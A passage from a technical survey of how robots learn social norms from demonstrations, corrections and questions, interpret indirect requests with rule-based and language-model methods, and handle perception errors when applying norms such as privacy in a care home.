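| Paid | Leaves | Paid | +100 |

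A robot can learn a reward machine from behaviour. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) use the fact that if a demonstrator acts differently in the same place after different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. For example, if a shopper at the exit leaves after visiting the till but turns back when they have not visited it, the machine needs at least two nodes. A solver then looks for the smallest machine in which the two histories in every such pair lead to different nodes.

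That method needs someone to define the events, such as "pays", beforehand. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), by the same researchers, learns the events too, in small grid worlds. It proves that knowing how the demonstrator acts after histories of up to *S* × *u*² steps is enough, where *S* is the number of states and *u* is the largest number of nodes the machine might have. For a shop with 437 positions and a two-node machine, the limit is 1,748 steps. Both papers also assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. In a real shop, honest customers rarely walk up to the exit before paying, so a robot might wait a long time to see one turn back.

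Rewards can therefore express norms about history once the robot has the right memory. The objection still matters for people who want to read what the robot has learned. They can read the table above almost as easily as a rule, but a network that has learned to keep the same information somewhere in its internal activity is harder to read.

### Inferring duties from demonstrations

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, have the robot learn norms before it practises the task at all. For each state, the robot records what the demonstrators did there:

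- If they always took the same action, the robot treats it as obligatory.
- If they took different actions, the robot treats each of those actions as permitted.
- The robot treats every other action as forbidden, unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

Suppose one shopper goes north from the entrance to fetch a basket and another goes east. The robot is permitted to make either move there. Further along each route, only one shopper has passed, so the robot has to make the same moves as that shopper. It uses reinforcement learning only to choose among permitted actions.

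They tried this in a simulated supermarket of 19 by 23 squares, or 437 states. Twelve monitors checked for violations such as shoplifting, bumping into people, blocking the exit and putting food back on the wrong shelf. The demonstrator was a program that had learned to fetch a basket by ordinary reinforcement learning with penalties for violations. From 1,000 of its trips, the new learner derived an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares where it had a choice of action. With so few choices left, it completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while an unconstrained learner took about 1,500 practice runs to become reliable.

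They also tried inverse reinforcement learning on the basket task. It recovered much the same reward as the one used to train the demonstrator, but took about 50 hours. That is very long for such a small grid, and may be due as much to their implementation as to the method. The result does show that even a correct reward contains no explicit norm that a person could read.

On the full shopping trip, an ordinary learner committed more than 50 violations per run early in training. Scheutz and Little report that their method commits none during or after learning. But the demonstrator had already learned from its own violations in the same simulation, so the violations had only shifted from the learner to the demonstrator. With people as demonstrators, the method would actually reduce the number of violations.

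### When habit looks like duty

The method guarantees zero violations by assuming that every demonstrated action violates no norm, that every action has exactly one possible result, and that the robot takes only demonstrated actions. None of these assumptions holds in a real shop. If a wheel slips or a customer nudges the robot onto a square that no demonstrator visited, every action there counts as forbidden, so the robot has no permitted way to leave. Scheutz and Little acknowledge this and suggest consulting a pretrained model or more general norms. In the basket task, the state also included only position, so a step that was harmless during the demonstration could cause a collision when another customer is standing there.

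*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) criticises the method for assuming that nobody in the training data breaks the norms. If one demonstrator shoplifts, the method treats walking out without paying as permitted.

Not all of the 278 obligations are rules of the shop. For example, no supermarket requires a customer on a particular square to walk north. The demonstrator walked north because that was the quickest way to the baskets, and Scheutz and Little concede that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one. If the robot said it went north because it was obliged to, it would accurately explain its behaviour but misstate the shop's rules.

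The same thing happens with more general norms. The robot infers these by comparing several trips, picking out the places that all of them pass through, and noting what changed from one place to the next. From two shopping trips it inferred duties to get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. A customer who looks around and buys nothing would break two or three of these duties, although no shop forbids it. If both shopping lists had included chicken, the robot could have inferred a duty to buy chicken as well. The inferred duties are also weaker than the norm they resemble. They require the customer to pay at some point in the trip, but they don't forbid leaving before paying, because that would require an "until" operator.

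Other methods that learn from watching have similar trouble. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) reports many false obligations when the learner has seen only a few journeys. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, use a more forgiving method. Their learner starts with 68 candidate norms and a low probability for each, and updates these as it watches:

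P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm)

When someone acts in a way that would be strange for a person obeying a norm, that norm is less likely to exist, but a single violation doesn't rule it out.

The simulated community gathers apples beside a river that it must keep clean. When the community followed five norms, the learner had accepted 83% of them on average after 300 steps, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For example, it decided that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, because the others had always cleaned the river before it got that dirty and so had never moved in those conditions. The learner also tended to conclude that farmers had no duty to pay their cleaners in apples. They did have this duty, but cleaners were hard to catch up with and payment often failed.

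In each case the robot has data about what people do but not about what they demand of each other. Under Malle and colleagues' definition, those demands separate norms from habits. More demonstrations will remove some false duties, because they will show shoppers taking more varied routes, but they won't remove false duties inferred from a habit that everyone shares.

### Corrections and answers

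A correction provides the missing evidence. When someone shouts "No, that's mine!" at a robot about to throw away a cup, the robot learns that it must not throw away this cup, that someone owns it, and that the ownership is probably the reason for the prohibition.

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a system that learns norms from prohibitions, permissions and directly stated rules. It stores norms as readable rules, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any". If someone forbids an action that no rule covers, the system starts with the broadest possible rule, such as "never throw anything away", and adds conditions until the rule no longer covers things it knows it may throw away. If someone allows an action that a rule forbids, it adds an exception. When someone states a rule directly, the system assumes that the rule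 may be too broad but never too narrow, following Grice's idea that speakers leave out what the context supplies. For example, someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it.

In a simulation with 20 blocks and three owners, the system had to learn three rules about throwing away owned blocks, picking up one person's blocks and collecting red blocks. When it had a verdict on every block and knew all the owners, its rules gave the right answer 99.5% of the time. With verdicts on a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, accuracy fell to 76%, compared with 58% for assuming that everything is allowed. The rules it learned from poor information often differed considerably from the true ones, even where their verdicts agreed. A person reading the learned rules could notice this and supply the right rule.

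When the robot learned as it worked, it needed about 6.3 corrections for 20 blocks. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have needed 15 when throwing blocks away but only 8.75 when collecting them, so learning saved few corrections in the collecting task.

The system can also reason from a norm back to the facts. If it already has the rule about owned objects and someone stops it from throwing away a cup, it raises its estimate of the probability that the cup has an owner. But the correction could also mean that its rules are wrong. Tan and colleagues handle this with a rough threshold: the system looks for new rules only when more than 10% of the verdicts it has received conflict with the old ones.

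They demonstrated the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. After one user had claimed an object, Baxter refused a second user's command to throw it away. When the second user then claimed the object as his own, Baxter threw it away. A robot that learns from what people say therefore also has to decide whom to believe. The system also could not learn norms about time, so it could not represent borrowing.

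A robot can avoid some of the guesswork by asking questions. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, took a Pepper robot to ten places on a university campus and let it ask up to three yes-or-no questions in each. It learned, for example, that it may talk quietly but not loudly in the office and the bathroom. It never asked about six of the 30 combinations of place and action, and its table left these blank, whereas the supermarket learner would have recorded prohibitions. The robot can use the blanks to choose what to ask next, though people will tire of answering.

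### Exceptions, and logs without labels

Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, use demonstrations more selectively than Scheutz and Little. A reinforcement learner first learns how to reach its goal, and the system then looks for actions that the learner favours but the experts never take. If cutting across the grass is the quickest route and no expert does it, something is probably stopping them. This is better evidence of a norm than the absence of an action alone, since it excludes actions that nobody had a reason to take. The system can still infer a norm where there is none if the experts dislike something that the learner's reward leaves out, such as a bumpy ride.

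A second program generalises these cases into readable rules, which a person can reject or refine. In a traffic simulation, Symplex learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light. Symplex enforces each rule through a penalty, which makes the rules defeasible. When Deane and Ray added a pothole and experts who drove round it, the system learned to avoid potholes and accepted the penalty for leaving the road, whereas a strict ban would have left it stuck.

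Newer rules carry larger penalties, which gave the right result here because the exception came second. A robot that learned about potholes first and pedestrians on the verge later would also get the right order, but only by luck. Deane and Ray illustrate the method with examples and give no performance figures. Setting weights on conflicting norms is a separate problem.

Many robots already produce large logs of acceptable behaviour, but nothing in these logs is labelled as a norm or a violation. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) infers norms from such logs by creating bad examples. It alters each recording so that the robot speeds, follows too closely or crowds the people in front of it. A language model then proposes formulas, and a search keeps short ones that fit the originals but not the altered copies.

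One learning procedure used recordings of people steering robots along pavements to produce 17 clauses that must hold at all times. One clause keeps the robot at least 0.48 metres from anything around it. Another requires 0.6 metres unless at least three people are nearby, so the robot may pass closer to people in a crowd than to a lone pedestrian. Applied to driving logs, the same procedure recovered the rule to stop at a red light. Using these rules to filter the actions of a simulated driving system that had not learned them cut collisions from 14 to 4.

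The researchers supplied only the direction in which each measurement gets worse, and the distances came from the data. Making the alterations up to 16 times stronger typically moved the thresholds by less than 1%. But the choice of alterations determines which norms the search can find, so someone still has to think of each violation beforehand, as with written rules. Removing the altered recordings about crowding erased 96% of the gain they had brought in detecting crowding violations.

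The pavement formula is also far from complete. In tests on simulated walks, it flagged about half of the contacts with people and raised a false alarm in 22% of the stretches without contact. Some clauses may not be norms. One keeps the steering command at or below exactly 1, which looks more like the limit of the joystick's range than a rule about pedestrians. The language allows formulas about order in time, such as "pay before leaving", but every clause in this formula is a limit on current readings.

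### What pretrained models bring

A pretrained language model has learned many norms from text, so it needs no demonstration of common ones, such as shoppers paying before they leave. *NormAct* (2026) tests robot planners on familiar unspoken norms like these, including turning off taps and staying out of private rooms. Pretraining helps less with customs specific to one place, and any nursing home has many of those.

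*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models pick up such customs. A model enters a simulated café or shop whose members follow an arbitrary norm, such as queuing in a zigzag or using only certain doors, and a red cross appears on anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the model has to complete new errands without breaking the norm. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm.

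The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other people's, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once wrongly treated keeping its distance from members of other groups as a norm. It observed others break this norm 173 times without penalty, but revised it only after receiving a penalty itself. The supermarket learner did the opposite and turned every observed step into a norm. A robot that has to break norms before it learns them would be poorly suited to a nursing home, so staff would do better to tell it the local rules.

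Telling a robot a rule adds that rule but doesn't show which ones it already has. In the system by Tan and colleagues, an engineer can print the norms, find the one that protects a former resident's belongings and delete it. A pretrained model has no such line to delete, so staff can instead write a contrary instruction, which may not work, or train the model further, which may also alter other behaviour. They can ask the model for a list of its norms, but editing that list changes nothing unless the robot uses it.

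Oldenburg and Tan suggest, but did not test, a way to use both. A language model could supply the starting probabilities for a list of explicit candidate norms, and the robot would then revise those probabilities from what it sees. The robot could start by assuming that paying is probably a duty and walking north probably isn't, and staff could still remove a norm from the list. The robot would need a reliable way to tell from its sensors when someone has paid.

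## Working out what a person is asking for

A care robot has a duty to do what residents ask, and residents often ask indirectly. In experiments by Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017), people tended to phrase their instructions to robots this way, especially in situations with established social conventions. People even repair a failed indirect request with another indirect one, as Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues note in *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* (2020). Robots that cannot understand such requests do their tasks worse and make a poorer impression, according to Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*

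Logic-based systems have dealt with indirect requests in two ways. Some reason about the speaker's plans to infer what goal would lead someone to say this now. This can work for unusual wording, but it takes a lot of computation, and the robot needs information about the plans people might have. Many indirect requests are stock phrases, so other systems store each phrase with its usual meaning. For example, "Could I have some water?" is nearly always a request for water.

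### A rule for "I could use some water"

A rule for a stock phrase has this form:

u ∧ c ⇒[α, β] i

The robot uses a rule that if someone says *u* in context *c*, it may infer the intention *i*. Two numbers, α and β, record the evidence for and against the rule. Williams, Núñez and colleagues added them in *A Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Approach to Understanding Indirect Speech Acts* (2014) because even a stock phrase doesn't always have its usual meaning. For example, someone who says "I'd love some cake" may be asking for cake or just talking about it.

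The numbers come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which extends ordinary probability. A probability of 0.5 can mean that a phrase turned out to be a request in half of a thousand cases, or that the robot knows nothing about the phrase. Dempster-Shafer theory keeps these situations apart by leaving some of the evidence uncommitted. It starts with a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and spreads a total weight of 1 over the non-empty subsets. Take the question of whether a woman wants the robot to fetch water. Some weight goes to "yes", some to "no", and the rest to the set that contains both, which means that the evidence does not decide between them. Two quantities follow for any set of possibilities A:

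- Belief, Bel(A), is the total weight on A and on every smaller set inside A. It measures the evidence that supports A.
- Plausibility, Pl(A), is 1 − Bel(not A). It measures everything that does not count against A.

In the rule, α is the belief and β the plausibility. The gap between them is the robot's ignorance.

Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, illustrate this with the sentence "I could use some water". In one case a customer says it to a waiter in a restaurant, and in the other someone says it to a training partner at the gym. Each time there are two possible readings, with these made-up intervals:

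| Setting | What the speaker wants | Interval | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | The listener to fetch water | [0.90, 1.00] | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Restaurant | The listener to know they are thirsty | [0.20, 0.30] | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gym | The listener to fetch water | [0.35, 0.65] | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Gym | The listener to know they are thirsty | [0.75, 0.95] | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

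A waiter should therefore bring water. At the gym, the sentence is probably just a remark about being thirsty, and the evidence on whether it is also a request is incomplete and evenly balanced. Wen and colleagues regard such rules as norms themselves, because the rules describe how a community expects listeners to interpret polite wording.

### Deciding when to ask

The robot may also be unsure what it heard and what situation it is in. Williams and colleagues combine these uncertainties with the rule's own. Suppose a man named Jim tells a robot "I need coffee", and a rule treats this as an order if the speaker believes the listener is a barista. The robot assigns 0.9 to having heard Jim correctly and 0.9 to Jim believing it is a barista, and the rule's own uncertainty interval is [0.85, 0.90]. Under one set of formulas, the belief that Jim is ordering coffee is the product 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85,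 or about 0.69, and the plausibility remains 0.90. If several rules bear on the same intention, the system merges their results.

The rule depends on what Jim believes about the robot. If he has no reason to think it makes coffee, he is probably not placing an order, even if it is a trained barista.

The robot then calculates from each interval whether it should ask what the speaker meant:

λ = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

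Here *p* = β / (1 + β − α), and *q* = 1 − *p*. The value *p* is the plausibility of a reading as a share of the combined plausibility of that reading and its opposite. λ is 0 when both are equally plausible and approaches 1 as the robot becomes certain either way. Williams and colleagues have the robot ask for clarification when λ is 0.1 or less. In the water example, λ for fetching water is about 0.56 in the restaurant, so the waiter needs no clarification. At the gym λ is 0, so a robot would ask whether the speaker wants some water.

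An engineer can look up which readings the robot considered, how much evidence it had for each and why it asked. If someone corrects the robot, the engineer can also see the rule's interval change. In one example, a rule starts at [0.8, 0.8] and a person's correction puts it at [0.5, 0.9] in the current context. The revised interval is [0.53, 1.0], so the robot keeps the rule but is much less sure of it.

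As with "not" in Prolog, two reasonable ways of implementing the same rule can make the robot behave differently, and a nurse would never see which one was chosen. Williams and colleagues compared two sets of formulas for combining evidence. In one case, the rule was very reliable, but the robot was almost certain that Jim did not take it for a barista. The formulas used above gave an interval of [0.002, 0.99], which makes the robot ask a question. The other set, which follows classical logic more closely, gave [0.99, 0.99], so the robot would have confidently concluded that Jim was ordering coffee. Williams and colleagues preferred the formulas that lead to a question.

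The 2014 paper tested the method only on worked examples. In *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions* (2015), Williams et al. ran the inference and the clarification questions on a mobile robot that took instructions in dialogue. Related mechanisms by Briggs and colleagues handled every indirect request in their experiments, along with other common forms. This suggests that a small set of rules can handle many indirect requests when the task is narrow.

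### Learning the intervals from people

Until 2020, designers set the intervals by intuition. Wen and colleagues instead estimated them from people's judgments. They first recruited 163 Americans online, showed them sentences such as "Could I have some noodles?" and asked what the speaker might have meant. The answers contained 25 different intentions, about five for each of the 19 sentences. Small changes in wording could change the most common answer. For "Could I have some noodles?" it was that the listener should get noodles, but for "I could use some noodles" it was that the speaker wanted the listener to know they were hungry.

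Another 37 people, on a college campus, then judged five of the sentences in context. They imagined themselves in a restaurant or at a friend's house, either working as a waiter or not. Each person considered two of these four situations and, from a list of six readings, ticked all that seemed right. An algorithm that Vasanth Sarathy and colleagues had developed for learning social and moral norms turned the answers into intervals.

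When the listener was a waiter, people took "Can you get some noodles?" as a request to fetch noodles in 84% of the answers, and the algorithm gave this reading the interval [0.57, 0.84]. Readings with the same level of agreement could get different intervals. Two other readings, that the speaker was asking for permission and that the listener should cook, each got 27% of the answers, but their intervals were [0.19, 0.46] and [0.02, 0.29].

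An interval is narrower when it is based on more answers. For a rule that applies in every context, all 74 sets of answers could be used, and the interval was only about 0.08 wide. For a rule about waiters, only about half of them could be used, and the interval was more than three times as wide. A robot that distinguishes more contexts therefore has less data about each one, unless someone collects more.

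The robot also needs a standard for which rules to keep. Wen and colleagues kept a rule if the midpoint of its interval was above a threshold. They kept 115 rules with a threshold of 0.5 and six with a threshold of 0.81. They expected a robot with more rules to need more clarification, since it would have more competing readings.

Under all six surviving rules, the speaker wants the listener to get noodles. The rules cover only three sentences, such as "Will you get me some noodles?", which name the listener and the action and hardly need interpreting. "Can you get some noodles?", said to a waiter, has a midpoint of about 0.71, so the robot would lose its rule for an ordinary restaurant request. With the lower threshold, it would keep that rule, but also one under which the speaker wants to order noodles. The two readings mean nearly the same thing to a waiter, and a customer would find it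 tiresome to be asked which one they meant.

Wen and colleagues' data show that people's judgments can replace a designer's guesses, at least for noodles. The researchers did not test the learned rules on a robot, so the data do not show that the rules would improve conversations.

### When a stock phrase is not enough

The same sentence can be a request in one situation and a plain question in another. If a carer asks a patient with an injured arm "Can you open the door?", the carer may want to know whether the patient is able to. Sarathy and colleagues argue that a single rule from phrase to meaning is too narrow for such cases and explains little. They break the inference into parts. Someone who uses "Can you do this?" as a request must want the listener to do it and believe that the listener is able, willing and obligated to do it.

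The program, written in answer set programming, checks these four conditions against what the listener knows about the speaker. It assumes, for instance, that people believe what they have seen. Suppose a resident watched the robot open the curtains yesterday and now asks whether it can open them. She already knows it can, so she is making a request. A technician who has just replaced the robot's arm may ask the same question and want only an answer. A robot that reasons this way can explain its interpretation by naming the condition that failed, whereas a robot with one stored rule can only report that the phrase matched.

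The condition about obligation means the robot needs norms even to understand what people say. If a resident says the room is dark, she may be making a request, because the robot has a duty to look after her. The same remark from a delivery driver in the corridor is probably not a request.

Sarathy and colleagues searched more than 15,000 utterances from recordings of people working on tasks together or directing a robot. They found only 20 pairs in which nearly the same words were a request in one place and a question in another. Their program interprets all 20 pairs correctly, but they developed it on those pairs, so this result does not show how well it would handle new ones. The rarity of such pairs suggests that the usual reading of a stock phrase is normally safe, although the search could not count ambiguous sentences that occurred only once.

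Unconventional wording is harder to handle. If a resident who wants the curtains opened says "I can't see the garden from here", the system finds no request because the sentence contains no stock phrase. Both Williams and colleagues and Wen and colleagues leave such remarks to plan reasoning, which they had not yet connected to their rules. An engineer can predict this failure by checking whether any rule covers the sentence, but a resident who doesn't know the rules will only notice that the curtains stay closed.

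### Interpreting requests without rules

A language model doesn't need a rule for each phrase. Its training text includes many exchanges in which one person hints at something and another responds, so it can often recognize a remark about the garden as a request about the curtains.

*MindPower* (2025), a system for planning a robot's actions with vision-language models, gives the model an example to follow in which a man named Alex says that it would be nice if he could drink some water. The model should then write out the robot's beliefs about Alex, its desires and its intentions, and finish with actions such as picking up a glass, pouring water and handing it over. The model generates the statement of belief as text, just as it does the plan, although the result may look like a derivation.

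Language models have become much better at working out what a person is asking for in a few years. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) asked people and models to classify 30 indirect prompts as mainly requests for information, requests for guidance or expressions of feeling. GPT-3.5 agreed with the most common human answer on 10 prompts, no better than guessing, while GPT-4 agreed on 22 and GPT-4o on 26. People agreed only moderately with one another, so no set of answers could have matched everyone's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes models as well below human performance at pragmatics, but it relies on a test from 2024.

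Later tests vary how much the speaker leaves unsaid. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, showed models a picture of a situation and an indirect request, with four possible interpretations. On the 45 English items, Gemini 3 chose the right one 93% of the time and GPT-5.2 82%. The two models' combined accuracy depended on the type of request:

| Type of request | Example | Accuracy |
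|---|---|---|
| Conventional phrase | "Can you open the window?" | 93% |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 100% |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 70% |

The models therefore correctly interpret many requests for which a system of stock phrases would have no rule. When they fail on mild hints, they often treat a request as a description of the scene. The percentages are rough, since each type has only a few items. The words and answer choices were often enough without the right picture. When Kim and colleagues swapped the pictures at random, Gemini 3 still scored 80% and GPT-5.2 73%. On 57 Korean items with the right pictures, the scores were 88% and 78%, and many of the errors came from missing cultural conventions.

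Models have more trouble when the words stay the same and only the situation changes. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) places questions such as "Don't you feel cold?" in different scenes. A timid guest who says this to a host sitting by an open window wants the host to close it. On 400 difficult items, o3 chose the right meaning 67% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%, compared with 88% for people. In one scene, an older sibling asks a younger one struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it to mean "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

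That gap overstates how often models misunderstand everyday questions, because Arai and Ren selected these items partly for disagreement between models and people, and GPT-4o wrote the scenes. The mistakes are still informative, since a care robot that takes kind offers for insults will misjudge what residents want from each other.

Reasoning at length before answering can make a model worse at understanding some of what people imply. If a nurse says that some of the residents have had lunch, most listeners infer that others have not. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) finds that reasoning models tend to drop this inference as they think. In Qwen3-8B, a small model, the inference became more common early in the reasoning, then less common than it was without reasoning. Yet thinking improved the models' grasp of meanings that depend on a particular situation. A robot that thinks for longer may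 therefore get better at understanding hints that depend on the situation but worse at inferring that some residents still need lunch.

Once a robot has understood the remark, it also has to find the object and handle it. *RoboIRGBench* (2026) tests models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. Models that did well when the instruction named the object became unreliable when they had to infer which object was meant from the conversation or the scene. Adding a stronger vision-language model helped in several cases, but many failures remained. In trials on real robots, some failures came from choosing the wrong object and others from the movement that followed.

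GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 are the newest models tested, and their successors may do better. No test ran both a language model and a rule-based system on the same requests, but the results still suggest different uses for the two. A set of rules is enough for a robot that takes a few kinds of order in a fixed setting, and its designers can say beforehand which phrases it will understand. In a resident's bedroom, where people talk freely, a language model will understand far more, but nobody can list in advance the remarks it will get wrong.

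### Which mug?

Norms can also settle what a request refers to. If someone in a shared kitchen says "Can you pass me a mug?" and there is one clean mug beside two dirty ones, they probably want the clean one. But if they are washing up, they probably want a dirty one. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) introduces SNIC, a test built from situations like this.

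They began with 120 handwritten scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object favoured by the norm won or tied for the most votes. A program then varied the objects and settings to produce 9,000 scenes. These cover seven norms, such as serving with clean items and not clearing away things that someone is using. They also cover two conflicts, one of which is whether to deal with a hazard or a dirty item first.

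The researchers presented the scenes to 12 language models in three ways. The first prompt contained only a description in English. The second added a formal description that listed each object and its properties as separate facts. The third also listed the norms.

| Model | English description | With formal description | With formal description and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | about 44% | about 44% | 70.5% |
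| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |

On average, stating the norms made a large difference, but stating the facts more precisely made none. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lack strong knowledge of such norms, although most can follow them when they are stated.

The jump to 99.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the listed norms to decide the right answers. The list gave the models the consideration that should settle an ambiguous request and, for conflicts, the concern that comes first. Without the list, a model that can state that people drink from clean mugs might still not use that fact to choose an answer, as the test required. A simple logic program could presumably solve every scene by applying the same norms to the formal descriptions. The advantage of GPT-4.1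 is that it can take the norms in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate them into logic.

The human answers are also a weak standard. Depending on the norm, only 31% to 65% of them picked the expected object alone, although many others included it along with further objects. Agreement between the judges, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.11 to 0.22, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can understate agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer, but this doesn't affect the low share of answers that picked only the expected object. GPT-4.1's 57% without the norms may therefore reflect real ambiguity as much as a lack of knowledge. The comparison with people is only approximate, because they could tick several objects.

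Nobody checked the 9,000 generated scenes separately, and they all come from 51 originals, so the test covers less variety than 9,000 independently written scenes would. Most of the models were small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini are now old. The scenes were also pure text that already described things as "clean" or "dirty", so the test did not measure whether a robot could perceive the difference.

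When it is unclear which mug a person wants, asking is often sensible, but SNIC excludes it by design. A robot that holds up the clean mug and says "This one?" doesn't need to work out what most people would have meant.

### Asking, and understanding the answer

Answering questions takes effort, so a robot should not ask about everything. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, give the example of someone at a desk who says "It's dark in here". In the evening the person wants the lamp turned on, and in the morning the curtains opened. But if the robot guesses wrong and acts at once, the person has to notice the mistake, undo it and explain again.

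In one study, 32 people worked with a robot that used GPT-4o to choose its words and actions. Each person did two tasks, stocking a pretend grocery shelf and preparing a pretend injection for a critically ill patient. For some people the robot always said what it had understood and asked before acting, and for others it simply acted. The robot also either interpreted requests correctly or, by design, misinterpreted them, for example by taking "Can you …?" as a question about its abilities. Because the mistakes were deliberate, the study measured how people reacted to misunderstandings, not how often GPT-4o makes them.

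People found the robot easiest to work with when it understood correctly and acted without asking. When it acted on a misunderstanding without asking, they had to find and fix the error themselves. In the medical task they valued being asked, even though it took more effort. The study was small, with 32 people spread over four versions of the robot. But the result makes sense, because people find a needless question reassuring when it is about an injection, even if they would find one about a tin of soup annoying.

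This is a problem for a fixed threshold like the one Williams and colleagues use, because λ measures only how uncertain the robot is, not how much harm a mistake would do. A designer could fairly easily account for harm by setting a higher threshold for opening curtains than for passing a spoon. An operator can also instruct a language model to ask before risky actions. It is harder to make the model ask only when it is unsure, because its uncertainty may not match people's. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) describes a guessing game in which listeners placed a clue such as "early winter" on a scale from hot to cold. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to human accuracy, but models' guesses varied less than people's. A robot that relied on the spread of a model's guesses might therefore not ask when people would disagree about the answer.

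The reply to a question may need interpreting as well. A resident who hears "Shall I open the curtains?" may nod, grimace or say nothing. Eo and Lim (2026), in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, compared how well models interpret indirect replies in words and replies without words. They represented the wordless replies in text, with emojis for faces, brief descriptions for gestures and an ellipsis for silence. o3's accuracy fell from 96% on spoken replies to 73% on wordless ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 94% to 54%, while people's fell only from 99% to 91%. Silence was the hardest, and the models averaged 45% on it.

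In that test, if someone asks a friend for help moving house and the friend says nothing, the right answer is that the friend is refusing. Eo and Lim told the models to assume that both people were taking part in the conversation, so the silence had to be deliberate. A care robot cannot assume this, because a fallen resident who doesn't answer may be unconscious.

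## Establishing the facts and noticing which norms apply

A robot that has understood a request still has to check the situation before it acts. When a resident asks it to open the curtains, it has to find out whether she is dressed and recognise that this matters. A logic-based robot recognises this automatically, because its inference engine applies the privacy rule to the facts it receives, but some of those facts may be false. A learned planner may perceive the room accurately and still ignore whether she is dressed when it plans.

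### From a wrong reading to a wrong act

The SLEEC rule for curtains depends on two readings: whether the resident is dressed, and whether she is highly distressed. Suppose each reading is wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the other, and the reasoning is flawless. If the resident is undressed and calm, the robot should keep the curtains closed, but it is sure to do so only if both readings are right. The share of such cases in which it wrongly opens them is:

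1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

This is nearly twice the error rate of either sensor, because misreading either her clothes or her mood is enough to open the curtains.

| Resident's actual state | Correct act | Readings that cause the wrong act | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undressed, calm | Keep closed | Anything except "undressed, calm" | 9.75% |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Open | "Undressed, calm" | 4.75% |
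| Dressed, calm | Open | "Undressed, calm" | 4.75% |
| Dressed, highly distressed | Open | "Undressed, calm" | 0.25% |

When the resident is undressed and distressed but a faulty camera registers her as dressed, the robot will still open the curtains, which happens to be right. A supervisor who checks only the robot's actions would not discover the fault. The rate is highest for the calm, undressed resident because three of the four readings lead the robot to open the curtains.

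An engineer can trade one kind of error for another by requiring stronger evidence before the camera reports "dressed". If the camera wrongly reported "dressed" in only 1% of cases, the robot would wrongly open the curtains in 5.95% of cases instead of 9.75%, but it would also refuse more residents who are dressed. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Dim light can hide both clothes and faces, and if the two readings always failed together, the 9.75% would fall to 5%.

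### A robot arm that obeys the law

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measures how such errors affect a robot that follows defeasible deontic rules. A simulated arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide, to the cell opposite its starting point. The cube may enter the centre cell only when a coloured sign permits it. When the sign is yellow, the cube must first visit a yellow check-in cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the cube may cross the centre. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the arm must stop.

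Learned components supply the facts. One network, called a world model, predicts what each possible push would do. A second, small network then extracts the cube's predicted position from the world model's internal numbers. The rules determine whether that position is legal, and the planner drops illegal pushes before the arm moves.

Each version of the arm made 400 runs, 50 from each of eight starting cells. With the rules in force, the cube's movements were lawful in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times the rate for an arm that ignored the rules. The cube reached its destination in only 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the unconstrained arm, largely because a single violation could turn the sign red and stop the cube. The arm responded to the sign, entering the centre on 7.4% of opportunities when the centre was forbidden and 53.5% when the sign was green.

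Partway through some runs, the researchers also added a rule that sent the cube back to its starting cell, and they cancelled any permission to use the centre. The cube was in the centre then in 152 of 400 runs. In 114 of those 152, a contrary-to-duty obligation to leave the centre got it out by the next step.

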